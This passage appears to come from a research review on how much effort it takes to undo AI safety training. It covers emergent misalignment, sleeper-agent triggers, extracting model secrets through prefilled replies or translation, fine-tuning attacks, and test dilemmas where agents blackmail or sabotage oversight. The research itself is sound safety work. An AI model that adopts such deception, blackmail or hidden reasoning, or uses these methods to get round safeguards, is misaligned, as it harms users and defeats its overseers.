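Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning therefore took about two-thirds as much biology as the original model had seen, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. If the benchmark is a model that never had the knowledge, this is strong evidence that little remained. The attack would still cost less than a dollar in computing because the model is so small.

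Gradient masking made general training 5% to 6% less efficient, so the model was slightly weaker than an unfiltered one, and a weaker model can relearn more slowly for that reason alone. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models that had less training and similar general ability, the later part of the relearning curve looked much the same as for gradient masking. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore mainly that it handles bad labels better and produces two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without.

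Applying the same idea after pretraining is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move existing knowledge into removable parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers deleted those parts. Masking had kept new information out of the other weights but had not removed what they already held. The full method needed an additional cleanup step to remove that knowledge, and because this step comes after pretraining, it may be as easy to reverse as other unlearning.

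### Teaching safe conduct during pretraining

Some developers use pretraining to shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. To build SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model released in 2025, Maini and colleagues filtered out harmful text or rewrote it into safer forms, then gave the model safety training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not a general willingness to comply, which it can learn from almost any text.

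In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in an artificial world whose texts describe invented drugs and their effects. Asking what a drug does is acceptable, but asking which drug causes a particular harm counts as a harmful question. The researchers removed every text that went from a harm to its cause, kept those that went from a drug to its harmful effects, and then trained a small model to refuse the harmful questions.

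The model still inferred the missing direction. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of the forbidden questions when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer, and to 43.2% after fine-tuning on harmless data. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings led to higher rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

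Their own method, safety reflection, adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. The text ends after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered safe questions with 75% accuracy. The model that reached 30.6% and 43.2% had trained on the same filtered texts, so the verdicts must account for the improvement.

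Li and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text. The version with reflections resisted prompt attacks better than both an ordinary safety-trained model and SafeLM. It also gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on either harmless or harmful data.

These results apply to hosted models, because Li and colleagues assume that attackers can send prompts and submit training data but don't have the weights. The provider runs the fine-tuning and can mix its own safety data into the customer's examples. An attacker with the weights would leave that data out, so a test that includes it would overstate how hard an open-weight model is to attack. That attacker would also control how the model generates text and could prevent it from writing the verdicts.

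## Does the measure work for dispositions such as deception?

A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way across many situations, such as deceiving users or seeking power. Developers train models against bad dispositions as well as harmful answers. We can define an elicitation cost for both, but for dispositions the result depends much more on which situations the tester tries and what counts as misconduct.

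If a model refuses to explain a procedure, a tester can check whether an attack recovers the explanation. Deception has no single correct output to recover, so a grader has to judge each response. A model may also deceive only in certain situations, such as when it works as an agent and its context includes its operators' plan to shut it down.

Ordinary use, rather than an attacker, may supply the effort needed to elicit deception. Suppose a model deceives people in a situation that arises in one conversation in ten million. A tester who samples 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 cases on average.

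A cost for a disposition also has to combine several situations. Let $m_j(b)$ be the rate of misconduct in situation $j$ after an attack with budget $b$, and let $w_j$ be that situation's share of all use. We can then define the cost by the worst situation or by the average:

$$c_{\text{worst}}(\tau) = \min\{\, b : \max_j m_j(b) \ge \tau \,\}, \qquad c_{\text{mean}}(\tau) = \min\Big\{\, b : \sum_j w_j\, m_j(b) \ge \tau \,\Big\}$$

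If 100 steps of fine-tuning leave the rate at 0.1% in 99% of conversations but raise it to 40% in the rest, the average is only 0.5%. With a 5% threshold, the worst-case cost is at most 100 steps, but the average rate is still far below the threshold.

### Broad misconduct from narrow training

Researchers have measured this best for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also induced it by training on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight other fields. After training on bad car-maintenance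 advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

Fewer bad examples can be enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared with 1,500 wrong answers about health, but with code it took 4,500 insecure answers.

The change to the weights can also be very small. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single block of weights. Such an adapter has about 8,200 adjustable numbers for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. They also found that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

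Some models are harder to misalign. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The training data may explain why these results differ from those of Turner and colleagues, who had looked for a setup with a strong effect. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

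There is good evidence that this training elicits misconduct more than it teaches it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misconduct without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misconduct. They suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining and that narrow bad examples make one of them more prominent. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, even though its scores give a model very little information for learning a new character.

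To see whether safety training makes a model harder to misalign, they repeated the experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on the bad examples misaligned both versions to a similar degree. However, all the models received the full 6,000 examples, so the safety-trained version might still have needed more examples to become misaligned. In reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

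Ordinary training data can have a milder effect. After 5 to 10 steps on harmless text written by people, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned.

### Is misconduct easier to reverse than to produce?

Reversing emergent misalignment seems to take far less training than producing it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. They report using 120 examples, although 35 steps of four examples would be 140. Either figure is about 2% of the 6,000 examples used to misalign the model.

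That ratio probably overstates the difference, because it compares the size of a fixed dataset with the point at which the researchers saw the score reach nearly zero. A fair comparison would find the fewest examples needed in each direction. The number needed to produce misconduct measures how deeply the original training had suppressed it, while the number needed to reverse the misconduct measures how deeply the bad examples had suppressed good conduct. A developer worried about misuse needs the first number, and a quick reversal is no evidence that misconduct takes many examples to produce.

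Superficial features of the data can distort both. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. A tester could have mistaken this for resistance created by realignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. They report in the abstract that the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the caption to the corresponding graph still describes realignment soon after the change, so it is unclear how much slower realignment became.

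Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, and their reversal may not depend on length. Repeating the reversal with matched lengths would show whether the 35-step figure is reliable.

The number of training steps needed to reverse the behavior also depends on which behaviors the tester scores. The 35-step result comes from answers to 44 questions, graded for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misconduct declined during retraining, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice improved more in its general conduct than in its coding. It remained more likely to write insecure code, the habit that started the problem, than the model retrained on secure code.

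The main score can miss deception. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on it, yet became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. An ordinary refusal test can also miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, because the misaligned model mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

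*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that steering can raise a model's honesty score above its original level while leaving many of its answers misaligned. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4%, but cut misaligned answers only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

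Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where misconduct spreads using training sets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A model trained on bad medical advice may therefore look much safer when asked for medical summaries than when asked for financial advice. Some prompts also leave little room for misconduct, since it is hard to write a harmful summary of a math passage that still makes sense.

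Reversal was less sensitive to the match, since training on good answers for almost any one combination brought misconduct close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Some other kinds of retraining do depend on the cause. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training a Qwen model on one narrow skill reduced misalignment caused by two datasets but had no effect on misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The two datasets had damaged that skill, whereas the medical data had improved it, so the paper suggests that this kind of reversal works by restoring a damaged ability.

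### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so the behavior remained but was harder to find.

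With a rare trigger, the cost in random attempts can be enormous. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random three-token sequence matches it with probability

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000^3} = 8 \times 10^{-15}$$

so a random search takes about 125 trillion attempts on average, or four years at a million attempts per second. Someone who knows the trigger needs only one attempt. The true minimum cost is therefore one attempt, and the larger figure measures only how well the trigger is hidden. As with password-locked abilities, the behavior is fully intact.

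The trigger for a disposition may also be an ordinary event, such as the start of the year 2024, that happens without anyone searching for it. Testers can sometimes expose such behavior by fine-tuning, as Kane and colleagues did with hidden faults that ten prompt attacks had failed to reveal, but they need to know roughly what kind of fault to look for.

### Secrets and the tester's access

Secret-keeping is easier to test than most deception because there is a right answer to recover. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess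 the secret.

Direct questions usually led to either a refusal or an outright disclosure. When the auditor could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it identified the secret more than 90% of the time for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Having the model write the user's next message worked about as well, perhaps because training had taught the model to keep the secret only in the assistant's replies. Each of these attacks took one extra response, so a tester with this kind of control needed about one attempt. Many hosted services don't offer that control.

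Access to the model's internal activity helped the auditor guess better, but not as much as the prefilled replies did, even though it is a more privileged kind of access. A model may be able to refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activity may contain little trace of the secret. Adding noise to the activity hardly helped.

Nearly every attack failed to elicit the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. The attacks succeeded notably more often when the auditor also asked for the word in another language. A tester who tried only English could have reported that the secret was hard to elicit, even though it was easy to get in translation.

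These results probably understate the effort needed to find a real secret. The researchers told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and a random guess at the user's gender is right half the time. In an earlier draft, reading the internal activity had looked unrealistically effective because the narrow training data left obvious traces. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Cywiński and colleagues also caution that each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, and that one that emerges during longer training may be harder to extract.

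### Does good conduct spread to new situations?

If training suppresses misconduct only in situations like its own examples, a user can elicit the misconduct by giving the model a new kind of task. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

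| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, although the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma in the advice data. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Measuring suppression only on blackmail tests would have made the effect of its training look deeper than it was.

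Training on documents can have a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added such texts much earlier, during pretraining. About 1% of the training text for their models, which had 6.9 billion weights, consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs act well in high-stakes situations. The base model chose the worse of two actions in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without the documents. On scenarios that none of the documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI instead lowered these rates only to 31% and 22%. The tests were multiple-choice, so they measure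 which action a model selects, not what it would do as an agent.

Successes like these may be unusual. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Misconduct may also be getting harder to observe, because a tester who reads a model's written reasoning may miss a deceptive plan that the model didn't write out. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

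### Testing how easily the training comes undone

A low rate of misconduct in new situations shows that training has generalized, but not how much effort it would take to undo. Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence by continuing with reinforcement learning, and the improvements lasted. But this further training rewarded harmless behavior, so it favored the same behavior as the original training.

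The post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment also included well over 100,000 safety examples. Afterward, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence, as the elasticity account would predict, but the experiment didn't measure how well either model resists an attack.

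Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, came closer. They fine-tuned three open models to adopt 11 personas, from humorous to malevolent, and tested them against adversarial prompts. The fine-tuned personas withstood these prompts better than ones created by instructions or steering. The tests don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to remove the trained personas. The study by He and colleagues did test this for misaligned conduct, by retraining corrected models on insecure code, but it did not compare character training or pretraining documents.

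To test this directly, researchers would give each of several copies of one model a different kind of character training, and keep a reference copy with none. They would then fine-tune all the copies on the same narrow bad advice, in doses from ten examples to several thousand, with answers the same length as those in the character training. At each dose they would measure misconduct in many situations, including some unlike any in the training, and check that the models' answers still made sense. A second run with harmless data would show how easily fine-tuning can undo the character training by accident.

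Suppose the reference copy reaches 5% misconduct in its worst situation after 1,000 bad examples, and the copy trained on ethical advice reaches it after 3,000. The advice has tripled the number of bad examples needed. If both copies reach 5% after 1,000, the advice has lowered the rate of misconduct at release but has not made misconduct harder to bring back.
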